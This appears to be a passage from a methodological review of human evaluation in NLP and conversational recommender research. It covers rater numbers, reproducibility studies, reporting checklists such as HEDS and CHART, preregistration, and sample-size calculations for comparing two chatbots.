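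Whether raters were trained is harder to guess, but Belz and colleagues could check this for 28 experiments whose authors answered their questions. In 24, the raters had no training, and in the other four it remained unclear. Only one experiment included a practice session. These authors had kept their files and were willing to help, so they were probably more careful than average. When a paper doesn't mention training, the raters most likely had none.

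The same correspondence showed that a reported detail can mislead. Some papers described their raters as experts, but when asked, the authors explained that the raters were graduate students or colleagues. In the newer survey, half of the papers that gave any information about raters' backgrounds reported using subject experts, but that figure is based on the authors' own descriptions.

### Two recommender papers from 2026

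Two recent papers on conversational recommenders mainly present new systems, and both teams have published their code.

*HARPO* (Raj, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that compares several lines of reasoning before it replies. Three raters scored its responses and those of rival systems on samples from three dialogue collections, two about films and one about fashion. On the ReDial film dialogues, HARPO averaged 4.01 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, against 3.46 for GPT-4.

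*Towards Effective Structured Context Modeling for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAMS, a system that keeps a structured record of what the user likes and runs a search to find the best next question or recommendation. Sixty people talked about films with DREAMS and three competing systems, and DREAMS ranked first on every measure.

| What a reader might ask | HARPO | DREAMS |
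|---|---|---|
| How many raters were there? | 3 | 60 people held conversations, and 10 labelled dialogues in a separate check |
| Who were they? | "Expert" raters, fluent in English, with experience of judging conversations | Crowdworkers with "diverse personas" |
| Where did they come from? | An unnamed crowdsourcing platform | Not stated |
| What was the pay? | At or above the local minimum wage | Not stated |
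| How much did they judge? | 200 samples from each collection | Number of conversations not stated |
| Did they know which system was which? | Not stated | Not stated |
| In what order did they meet the systems? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How closely did they agree? | Kappa from 0.71 to 0.79 | Kappa of 0.71, without saying on what |

HARPO calls its raters "expert annotators" in the main text but says in the appendix that they came from a crowdsourcing platform. Both descriptions can be true if "expert" means experienced at rating conversations, but a reader cannot tell whether the raters knew anything about films or fashion. According to the appendix, raters either gave scores or chose between two responses, and could skip unclear items. The results include only the scores, not the choices or the number of skipped items.

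Some figures do not match. Agreement is reported as above 0.74 in the main text and above 0.72 in the appendix, but the lowest value in the table is 0.71. HARPO's lead over GPT-4 for recommendation quality on ReDial is 0.55 in the text and 0.60 in the table. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion. A larger problem is that readers cannot tell where the human ratings of relevance and diversity came from. Raj and colleagues support HARPO's automatic satisfaction score with correlations between its parts and human ratings of relevance, diversity and satisfaction, but their table of human ratings has no separate scores for relevance or diversity.

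The biggest unknown in most three-rater studies is whether all three raters saw a similar lead. Raj and colleagues do not give each rater's average, but the high agreement between their raters helps to answer this. A kappa of about 0.75 means that two raters gave the same score roughly four times in five, assuming they would have matched by chance about 30% of the time. If their other scores differed by one point, the leads they gave HARPO could differ by at most about half a point, and probably by much less. So HARPO's lead of 0.55 probably does not come from one enthusiastic rater. Such high agreement also needs explaining, since raters in other dialogue studies seldom come close to it on a five-point scale. Training or discussion between the raters could explain it, but the paper mentions only a short task description and examples.

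The DREAMS study used far more people, and Zhang and colleagues defined their error types precisely enough for others to apply. But the 60 participants had preset film preferences, so they were first-party raters playing a role rather than people looking for a film. It is also unclear who labelled the errors in their conversations. Each person held separate conversations, so a kappa of 0.71 makes sense only if several people judged the same dialogues afterwards.

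In the separate check, ten people labelled 50 dialogues to test the model judge that scored the main experiments. They agreed with each other fairly well, with an alpha of 0.74 for one type of error and 0.68 for another, and the judge mostly matched them. But all 50 dialogues came from DREAMS, so the check can't show whether the judge is as accurate on dialogues from the rival systems.

The margin of error depends on the number of conversations, which is not reported. If 60 people each talked to each system once, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of about 13 percentage points. In simulated conversations about ReDial films, DREAMS succeeded 12 points more often than its closest rival. A lead of that size among 60 people could easily be due to chance.

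None of this shows that either study was done badly. Raj and colleagues probably report more of the 20 surveyed details than the median paper does. They also acknowledge that their human assessment was limited and that a larger study with more varied raters would provide stronger evidence. Both teams may have shuffled the systems and hidden their names from raters, as careful researchers usually do, but readers have no way to know.

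### What happened when researchers asked for the details

The ReproHum project, led from Dublin City University and the University of Aberdeen, aimed to learn which features of a human evaluation make its results easier to reproduce by having several laboratories repeat the same published studies. Belz and colleagues first had to find repeatable studies.

| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Papers found by searching for "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 papers |
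| After removing unsuitable or expensive studies | 116 papers |
| Authors replied | 45 papers |
| Authors supplied enough information to continue | 20 papers with 28 experiments |
| The team could establish every detail it needed | 15 papers with 20 experiments |
| Chosen for repeats | 6 experiments |
| No flaw found | 1 experiment |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers were repeatable from public information alone. Only 39% of authors replied, even after reminders, and many of those could not help. Most often they had been graduate students at the time and had since moved on without keeping the files. Some worked for companies that would not release the information. Even after long exchanges, the project's researchers sometimes could not find out how many people had taken part or which texts they had judged. Dialogue was the topic of 22 of the 116 papers, but of only one of the 20 fully documented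 experiments.

The files then exposed problems that no reader of the papers could have found. Belz and colleagues list six:

| Flaw | How it could affect the comparison of A and B |
|---|---|
| Errors in the published scores made systems look better or worse than they were | The lead could be a copying mistake |
| The number of items in the paper did not match the files | The margin of error would be wrong |
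| The researchers meant to shuffle the items, but the shuffling failed | Raters' changing standards could favour one system |
| Raters did very different amounts of work, although the paper reported equal amounts | One lenient rater could lift one system |
| Some raters faced improvised attention checks, and the work of those who failed stayed in the data | Careless ratings would remain in the averages |
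| The researchers used the answers of a preferred rater instead of an average | The result would reflect one person's taste |

Unequal workloads can seriously distort a comparison. Suppose one rater scores everything a full point higher than the others. If that rater supplies 150 of B's 300 ratings but only 60 of A's, B's average rises by 0.5 and A's by 0.2, which alone gives B a lead of 0.3. Choosing a preferred rater can have an equally large effect if the researchers have already seen the scores. With the spreads assumed earlier for A and B, the scores of the rater who most favours B would show a lead almost 0.3 larger than the average lead across all three raters.

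Requiring fuller reporting would have exposed only some of these flaws. Researchers would have had to disclose that they used a preferred rater when describing how they combined ratings. But if their shuffling had failed without their knowledge, they would have reported in good faith that the items were shuffled, and only checking the files would have revealed the error.

Five of the six experiments had flaws, which is alarming, but the sample is tiny. Even if the six had been drawn at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The project instead chose them from among the best documented studies, aiming for a balance of features. The rate among papers whose authors never replied is unknown, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be lower. Belz and colleagues kept the papers anonymous to protect their authors, so nobody else can check how much each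 flaw changed the results.

### What happened when other teams repeated the studies

A study is repeatable if another team has what it needs to run it again in the same way, and reproducible if the new results are close to the original ones. The ReproHum project planned to change only the raters at first, then also change the number of raters or the difficulty of the task.

Even the first stage was too ambitious in its strictest form. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, explain that the project stopped trying to resolve every uncertainty about the original studies. They reason that an evaluation should hold up despite small differences. When a detail remained unclear, the coordinators agreed on a sensible solution, and both laboratories repeating that study used it.

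ReproNLP, a series of joint exercises in which laboratories report such repeats, uses two main measures of how closely a repeat matches the original. The first, CV*, is a version of the coefficient of variation. With one repeat, it is almost exactly the gap between the two scores as a percentage of their average, once the scale has been shifted to start at zero. ReproNLP calls values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. The second measure is the share of system pairs that come out in the same order both times.

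The results in Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, range from almost perfect to hopeless:

| What raters judged | Raters in the original | Raters in each repeat | Average CV* | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How informative cross-lingual summaries were | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | unknown | 120 | 4 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
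| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept the meaning | 6 | 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of document summaries | 4 | 4 | 34 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Factual errors in definitions of scientific terms | 2 | 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |

For a claim such as "B is better", whether a repeat study ranks the systems in the same order matters more than CV*. Suppose A originally scored 3.6 and B 3.9. If stricter raters later gave them 3.2 and 3.5, CV* would be about 17 for A and 15 for B, which is only medium, even though B's lead was unchanged. If the repeat instead gave A 3.8 and B 3.7, CV* would be about 7 for both, which is good, but A would now be ahead. Belz and colleagues report that they have never seen excellent CV* values together with a very different ranking, but this could easily happen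 with systems as close as A and B.

The study of children's stories is a real example of the first pattern. All three sets of questions and answers scored 0.6 to 0.9 points lower in the repeat but ranked in the same order.

The document summaries are closest to the design of A and B, with two systems and a handful of raters. The raters ranked the two summaries of each document first and second, so the scale ran from 1 to 2. The system that won the original study led by 0.19 there, led by 0.06 in one repeat and trailed by 0.03 in the other. One case is weak evidence, but we would expect the lead to shrink like this if the small original study had overestimated it.

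The scientific definitions show that results can change in a repeat even on questions of fact, where careful raters should mostly agree. Two raters decided whether a definition contained an error, and they could look up anything they liked online. In the original, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so a large difference between systems had almost disappeared. Checking a scientific definition takes more knowledge and patience than checking whether a film exists, and two raters are too few to average out differences in knowledge or patience.

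None of the evaluations listed in the 2025 overview, which covers 2023 to 2025, had people rate a chatbot's conversations. The closest is a study of meeting summaries in the 2024 round. In the original study, four raters scored how informative summaries from seven sources were, including the reference summaries supplied with the data. Two laboratories then repeated the study from the same instructions. The reference summaries scored 4.70 out of 5 in the original, 4.60 in the first repeat and 2.40 in the second. The first repeat ranked 18 of the 21 pairs of sources in the same order as the original. The second matched on 12, hardly more than the half expected by chance. With only one repeat, the original would have looked reliable or unreliable depending on which laboratory ran it.

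For chatbots themselves, the best evidence remains the repeat that Ji and colleagues made of their own study.

In the 2025 round, when a repeat disagreed with the original or with another repeat, Belz and colleagues tried to settle the conflict with language models. They gave several models the raters' instructions and checked which side the models' results supported. For the scientific definitions, the results clearly favoured the original. For the document summaries, they matched the original winner by only 0.02 points, which is almost no support. The results for the rewritten sentences fell in between. The method is a reasonable extra check, but models can share a bias with one group of raters, so their results cannot decide which group was right.

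### Whether fuller reporting brings closer results

The original researchers gave the project very detailed information, but the laboratories' results still ranged from nearly identical to unrelated. So a full description is not enough to make a study reproducible.

These results don't rule out a link between reporting and reproducibility, because the project could repeat only studies with cooperative authors and detailed records, and that selection could hide one. A fairer test would compare how much each original paper had published with how closely its repeats matched. Even a link found this way might exist because careful researchers both write fuller reports and run better studies. In that case, making a careless group report more details would not improve its results.

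Evaluations with larger panels did tend to have closer results when repeated. The 2025 overview lists 26 sets of evaluations from three years of ReproNLP. Fourteen began with at least seven raters or, where the original number is unknown, had that many in the repeats. In 13 of these, the average CV* was below 23. The median across all 14 was about 13, compared with about 27 for the 12 sets with smaller panels. The variance formula for B's lead also supports using larger panels, though many of these studies also differed in their tasks and recruitment. Three of the closest results came from a single study with only three raters.

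Belz and colleagues also suggest that relative judgments, such as choosing the better of two texts, are more reproducible than direct scores. The average CV* was 16 for relative judgments and 23 for direct scores. But most of the relative judgments came from large panels, and most of the direct scores from small ones. Separating the two factors removes the advantage:

| | At least seven raters | Fewer than seven raters |
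|---|---|---|
| Relative judgments | average CV* of 13 (9 sets) | average CV* of 31 (2 sets) |
| Direct scores | average CV* of 7 (2 sets) | average CV* of 27 (8 sets) |

Direct scores came out slightly closer in both columns. This is not evidence in favour of direct scores, because two of the cells contain only two sets, and sets with one repeat are not strictly comparable to sets with two. But the result does mean that the number of raters could account for the whole difference.

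Counting tasks produced the two worst values, 150 for repeated information and 85 for contradicted facts. These may be high partly because CV* grows as the average approaches zero. If one study finds an average of 0.1 errors per text and another finds 0.3, the absolute gap is small, but CV* is about 100.

A full description of a study narrows down the possible reasons for a failed repeat. The two laboratories that repeated the meeting-summary study worked from the same instructions, so their disagreement probably came from the eight people they recruited. If the instructions had left gaps and each laboratory had filled them in its own way, the disagreement could have had many other causes.

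Publishing the individual ratings also helps, but only if researchers explain what they did with them. The project had the raters' original answers from a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. Belz and Thomson report that both laboratories recalculated the systems' scores from those answers, and that their results matched neither the published figures nor each other. The study of rewritten sentences gave its scores only in a bar chart, so the laboratory that repeated it had to estimate them by counting pixels.

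## Reporting standards and sample sizes that would make studies comparable

Complete records would have spared that laboratory from counting pixels, but they aren't enough to make studies comparable. Two studies are comparable when a reader can attribute a difference between their results to the systems rather than to the raters, questions, dialogues or procedure.

Suppose one paper reports that A scored 3.6 with students who rated their own conversations, and another reports that C, a third film recommender, scored 3.9 with Prolific workers who read transcripts. Both papers describe every step, so the reader can see that the raters and their tasks differed, but still can't tell whether C is better than A. Good reporting shows whether two studies are comparable, but researchers have to plan ahead to make them comparable, for example by asking the same questions or including the same older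 system.

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues found in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* that language generation researchers used such varied methods and criteria that results are hard to compare across papers. A shared criterion name can hide these differences. For example, two papers may both report "informativeness" when one asked whether a reply contained a lot of information and the other asked whether it contained what the user needed. A long-winded recommender could score well on the first question but poorly on the second.

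### What the existing standards ask for

The most thorough standard is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a form for recording any study in which people judge language technology. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced it so that researchers would describe their studies in the same format. Version 2.0, presented in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022), has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more about each quality that raters judge. A study with a single overall score, like that of A and B, therefore needs 46 answers, while one that uses all 18 dimensions of the CRS-Que questionnaire needs 335.

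*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), the current version, splits compound questions so that each covers one fact. One question about the kind of raters became four: whether the raters are experts in the subject, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew any of them, and whether any researcher was also a rater. New questions cover how consistently raters repeat their own judgments, which can help to separate taste from carelessness. The form now has about 40 general questions and 20 for each quality.

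HEDS has two gaps that matter for a study like that of A and B. It has no separate question about the order in which raters see the systems, although one of the flaws the ReproHum project found was a failed shuffle. It also calls for a power analysis in every study, but its question about power covers only the sample of outputs. The group could ignore the differences between its three raters, calculate that 100 dialogues per system give 84% power to detect a lead of 0.3, and enter that figure in good faith. When those differences are included, the power is about 16%.

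The Responsible NLP (natural language processing) checklist is shorter and reaches far more authors. Anyone who submits a paper through ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has to complete it. *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced the checklist as "intended to inform and educate". Its section on human participants covers the full instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics review and demographics. These items protect raters at least as much as they help readers. The section doesn't cover the number of raters, agreement between them or statistical power. Authors may also answer "No" to any question if they justify it.

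Reporting checklists omit other parts of evaluation too. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024, sorted the concerns raised in them into 22 types, and checked two checklists for each type. The ACL checklist covers eight, the checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, covers six, and fourteen appear in neither. Dhar and colleagues count human evaluation as covered because both lists have items on instructions and pay, but neither has an item on experimental design, the settings that determine a test's statistical power, or whether a test measures what it should. Researchers may also be paying less attention to power, since none of the 80 reviewed papers from 2022 to 2024 raised it, though the review did not try to include every paper.

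In medicine, the CHART guideline covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. To develop it, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, began with 137 published studies, fewer than 40% of which reported such basics as the date the researchers questioned the chatbot. They collected candidate items, had 531 people vote on them, and settled on 12 items with 39 parts after three meetings of a 48-member panel. The *CHART Checklist* requires authors to state the number and characteristics of the "team members" who evaluated the answers, whether they knew which chatbot they were judging, and how the researchers chose the sample size. The phrase "team members" suits a panel of doctors better than paid crowdworkers. CHART has no item on agreement between raters or on excluded ratings.

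In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short card that summarises a language model's test results. It has fields for languages, benchmarks, metrics, prompts and safety tests, but none for raters. The metrics and prompts fields would suit a study that uses a model as the judge. A company reporting human ratings of its chatbot would have to put the details in the footnotes.

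| Detail | HEDS 3.0 | Responsible NLP checklist | CHART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recruitment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay | Whether, not how much | Amount | No |
| Exact question or instructions | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Order of the systems | No | No | No |
| Whether raters knew the system | Indirectly | No | Yes |
| Excluded raters or ratings | Yes | No | No |
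| Agreement between raters | Yes | No | No |
| Reason for the sample size | Power of the output sample | No | Yes |

### Deciding before the ratings arrive

All of these forms can describe a finished study, whereas preregistration means writing down the plan beforehand and storing it on a website that records the date. On a typical preregistration form, researchers state what they expect to find, what they will measure, which analyses they will run, which observations they will exclude and how many they will collect (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021, *Preregistering NLP research*).

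Setting the exclusion rules in advance stops a group from dropping raters until its preferred system wins. Setting the sample size prevents optional stopping, where researchers keep collecting data until they like the result. If two systems don't differ, a group that tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant difference will get a false positive about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

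van Miltenburg and colleagues could find only four papers in the ACL's archive that mentioned preregistration. One reason may be that building a system involves trial and error, which nobody can plan in detail. They suggest preregistering just the human evaluation, which fits the case of A and B well. The group can tinker with B for a year and still fix its rating plan the day before the first rater starts.

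Without registration, readers can't check the researchers' account of what they decided and when, even if it is accurate. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, a study of chatbot advice about bacterial vaginosis, reports that the researchers chose their criteria and statistical methods before scoring the answers but did not register a protocol.

Preregistration has limits. A vague plan lets researchers make choices later, and a dishonest researcher can register several plans or register a study after running it. Researchers may also have good reasons to change a plan, which is acceptable if the paper reports the changes. Some journals in other fields offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. In the comparison of A and B, this would remove the temptation to find one ahead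 of the other. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journal that offered registered reports.

### Whether checklists change what researchers do

The best evidence comes from Kunilovskaya and colleagues' survey of 1,603 papers. They scored each rating or labelling task by the share of relevant details that the paper reported. They then fitted a regression that allowed for a jump in scores in 2022, when the ACL conferences introduced their checklist, and a change in the trend afterwards. The jump was too small to count as a substantial improvement, and scores then rose more slowly than before.

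Scores may have levelled off partly because studies that evaluate models became more common after 2022, and these report less than studies that build datasets. The changing mix can't be the whole reason, since scores for dataset studies levelled off at the same time. The checklist may also have formalised habits that were already spreading, since it drew on a NeurIPS list from 2021. The survey had no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist, so it can't show what would have happened otherwise.

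The result is less discouraging than it looks, because the scores include details that the checklist doesn't cover, such as the number of raters and their training. Pay is a fairer test because it had been on the ACL checklist since late 2021, yet only 29% of the papers from 2024 and 2025 that Mei and colleagues read reported it. Some authors may have reported pay only on the checklist form, which readers could not see.

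The conferences now publish the completed checklists of accepted papers, starting with EMNLP in late 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Authors may take more care when colleagues can read their answers, but the survey's data end in 2025, so it can't show whether they do.

HEDS has spread mainly where organisers require it. Participants in the 2021 forerunner of ReproNLP all completed the form, but Shimorina and Belz knew of only three other uses at the time. CHART had a stronger start, with six journals publishing it simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research. Researchers soon attached completed checklists to their papers, as in *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, on vegetarian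 and vegan nutrition, and *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*. It is unclear from these examples whether CHART improves the studies that use it.

### Objections to longer forms

The usual complaint about HEDS is the effort it takes. Shimorina and Belz admit that it is a considerable burden and that it mostly benefits later researchers rather than the people who fill it in. In 2022 they planned a version that would take half the effort, but version 3.0 has more questions than version 2.0. Belz and Thomson reply that the work shrinks with practice and that the gain in rigour outweighs it. For A and B, three raters who each read 200 transcripts at two minutes per transcript spend 20 hours in total. A form that took three hours would add 15% to that. This seems reasonable for a paper whose main claim depends on the ratings, but a lot for a quick check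 in an appendix.

Researchers can also fill in reporting forms without much thought. One team's completed CHART checklist for a preprint gives little more than a page number for each item. The entry for sample size refers to page 9, which could contain a careful calculation or a single weak sentence. A form that requires the actual number or wording is harder to fill in mechanically. Releasing the ratings also helps, because readers can check some of the answers against them.

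Higher standards may cost small teams less than they expect. Reporting takes time but almost no money. At £9 an hour, the rate in Joko and Hasibi's study, the 600 ratings of A and B cost about £180 however many people supply them. Paying 100 raters to spend ten minutes each reading the instructions adds £150 before platform fees. Using 100 raters instead of three would therefore cost roughly £330 in total and raise the power to detect a lead of 0.3 from 16% to 80%. Higher standards are more likely to shut out small teams that study languages with few online workers or need doctors or other experts as raters.

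A more serious worry is that a standard will keep a poor method in use. HEDS mostly avoids this because it records what researchers did and doesn't prescribe a scale or a question. Custom can have the same effect as a standard. None of these standards recommends three raters, yet the median number is three. Standard questions do carry the risk, but a team that thinks it has a better question can reduce it by asking both the standard question and its own for a while.

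Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting raters' demographic backgrounds when the judgments are subjective, but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive details they don't need.

### A minimum record

A short record that every study completes would be more useful than a long one that few complete. The record below has 12 items, each of which lets a reader detect a particular error. The details in the entries for A and B are invented.

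| Item | Entry for A and B | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and population | People looking for a film would rate B higher than A | A result from one kind of rater stretched to everyone |
| Systems | A, 2023 release; B, version 1.0; both run in March 2026 | An outdated, weakened or altered rival |
| Dialogues | 100 per system, with 200 paid users assigned at random; none discarded | Hand-picked conversations, or easier requests for one system |
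| Raters and workload | 3 raters; each scored all 200 dialogues once | Many ratings from few people, or a lenient rater who scored more of B's dialogues |
| Background and ties | Graduate students in the group's department, native English speakers, daily chatbot users; the authors know them; none worked on A or B | Raters unlike the people in the claim, or with a stake in the result |
| Question and viewpoint | "How good is this conversation overall?", from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good); third-party | Different qualities under one name |
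| Instructions, training and pay | Full text online; two practice dialogues; £12 an hour | Coaching that rewards B's strong points, or pay too low for careful reading |
| Order and blinding | A new random order for each rater; system names hidden | Shifting standards or favouritism |
| Dates of rating | 4 to 15 May 2026, both systems together | Scores from different periods treated as equivalent |
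| Exclusions | Rules registered beforehand; nobody excluded | Removal of raters who preferred A |
| Sample size | Only three raters available; smallest detectable lead about 1.1 points | A missed difference mistaken for equality, or collection that stopped at a convenient moment |
| Result and uncertainty | Lead of 0.3, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.2; the raters' own leads were 0.00, 0.25 and 0.65 | An interval that ignores differences between raters, or a lead that one person produced |

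The paper's original sentence, "B is better", left out important details that fit in less than a page. One rater saw no difference between the systems, and another contributed more than 70% of B's lead. All three raters know the authors and are a narrow sample of people looking for a film.

Agreement between raters isn't on the list because, for a claim about averages, how much higher each rater scores one system than another is more informative. A study that relies on scores for single dialogues, or uses human scores to check a model judge, should also report how reliable those scores are.

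Readers can check the workload, order, exclusions and result if the group releases its full file of ratings. They have to take most of the other entries on trust. Reporting an entry is still better than omitting it, because someone may later disprove a specific claim if it is false.

### How many raters and dialogues each claim needs

None of the standards sets a minimum sample size, and a single minimum for every study would make little sense because the number needed depends on the claim. The next table collects the earlier calculations and adds some for smaller leads and for groups of people. Except in the rows for one dialogue, the figures give 80% power at the 5% significance level.

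| Claim | Size of the effect | Sample needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer B to A | 65% prefer B | 85 people | One vote per person, no ties |
| | 60% prefer B | 194 people | Same |
| | 55% prefer B | 783 people | Same |
| B has a higher average score from third-party raters | Lead of 0.3 on a 1-to-5 scale | 100 raters and 100 dialogues per system (600 ratings), or 30 raters and 300 dialogues per system (600 ratings) | Spreads of 0.3 for raters' preferences, 0.5 for dialogues and 0.9 for the residual |
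| | Lead of 0.15 | 100 raters and about 1,100 dialogues per system (2,200 ratings) | Same spreads, one rating per dialogue |
| B has a higher average score from its own users | 0.3 standard deviations | 350 people, half with each system | One conversation and one score per person |
| One dialogue deserves a particular score | Reliability of 0.75 | 7 raters for satisfaction, 22 for humanness | Single ratings as reliable as in the ReDial study by Müller and colleagues |
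| Two groups of people differ in their view of B | Leads of 0.4 and 0.2 | About 100 people per group, 4,000 ratings in total | Each person reads 10 dialogues from each system; both groups read the same dialogues equally often |
| | 65% of one group and 55% of the other prefer B | About 380 people per group | One vote per person, no ties |

Comparing groups of raters takes many more ratings than comparing systems overall. Detecting that B leads by 0.3 overall takes 600 ratings, but detecting that its lead is 0.2 larger among younger people takes almost seven times as many. The second estimate combines the errors in both groups' leads, and the difference between two leads is usually smaller than the leads themselves. A study with just enough raters for its main result will therefore seldom have enough to compare age groups or countries.

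The rows for third-party scores depend on spreads that are only illustrative. If raters' preferences vary by 0.5 points instead of 0.3, the smallest lead that the design with 100 raters and 100 dialogues per system can detect rises only from 0.30 to 0.32 points. For the original design with three raters, it rises from about 1.1 to 1.6. A larger panel thus also protects a study against a wrong guess about how much raters differ, but it gives less protection against a wrong guess about how much the dialogues differ. If dialogue quality varies by 0.8 points instead of 0.5, the smallest lead the 100-rater design can detect rises to 0.39.

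A conference that wanted one simple rule could defensibly require at least 30 raters for claims about average scores. With that many raters, having to estimate the spread of scores from the sample adds almost no uncertainty, and a study can offset much of the remaining error by adding dialogues. The rule would not suit questions of fact, on which careful raters hardly differ, or pairwise studies with one vote per person, where 30 votes can reliably detect only a very strong preference.

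### Linking one study to the next

Even large, fully documented studies need something in common to be comparable, and the most useful thing to share is a baseline, an older system that each study's raters score at the same time as the new one. Suppose system B leads baseline A by 0.3 in one study and system C leads A by 0.5 in another. Subtracting A's score in each study removes the effect of how strict its raters were, so C's estimated lead over B is 0.2.

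This indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one. With 100 raters and 100 dialogues per system in each study, each lead has a standard error of 0.11, but C's lead over B has a standard error of 0.15, so the interval around the 0.2 runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. Both studies would have to be twice as large to match the precision of one direct comparison. The method also assumes that the two panels have similar backgrounds. If B's raters were young and C's were old, age could account for part of the 0.2.

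The baseline must also stay the same, which is difficult with commercial chatbots. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice on vitamin D for children, points out that one chatbot name may refer to different models over time. The study of lung cancer chatbots likewise limits its findings to the period in which it collected the answers. Researchers can avoid this by storing the baseline's dialogues and having each new panel rate the same transcripts. If both studies used the same 100 transcripts of A, the error from sampling A's dialogues would cancel out, and the standard error of C's lead over B would fall from 0.15 to 0.13. First-party studies can't do this because each user has to hold a new conversation, so they need a baseline that researchers can download and run unchanged.

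Every baseline eventually becomes too weak for useful comparison. Once nearly all new systems beat it easily, raters may give them all 4s and 5s, and the scores no longer distinguish them. Before the field drops a baseline, one study should have the same raters score both it and its replacement, so that older results can still be compared with newer ones.

The second link is a shared question, with the same wording, number of scale points and labels. Belz and Thomson recommend matching each quality to a standard list of names and definitions, which helps readers recognise when two studies measured the same thing. However, a standard name can't make up for different wording on the raters' screens. For film recommenders, one question about overall quality and one about usefulness would be a reasonable start. Raters should answer these before any questions the team adds, because a long series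 of questions about humour, for example, could affect how they judge the whole conversation.

Studies are easier to compare when they publish their individual ratings. A useful file has one row per rating, with the rater's identifier, the dialogue, the system, the question, the score, the rating's position in that rater's session, and whether the researchers excluded it. The identifiers should be random codes with no personal details attached. Without identifiers, readers can't tell whether 300 ratings came from three people or from 300. With the full file, another team can recalculate the averages, test a different exclusion rule, apply an ordinal model or combine several studies.

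If studies released their ratings, estimates could also replace the guesses behind the table of sample sizes. With three raters, the 95% interval for the spread of their leads runs from about half to six times the estimate. But if ten such studies released their ratings, and people differed about as much in each, the combined interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate, which is precise enough to plan the next study.
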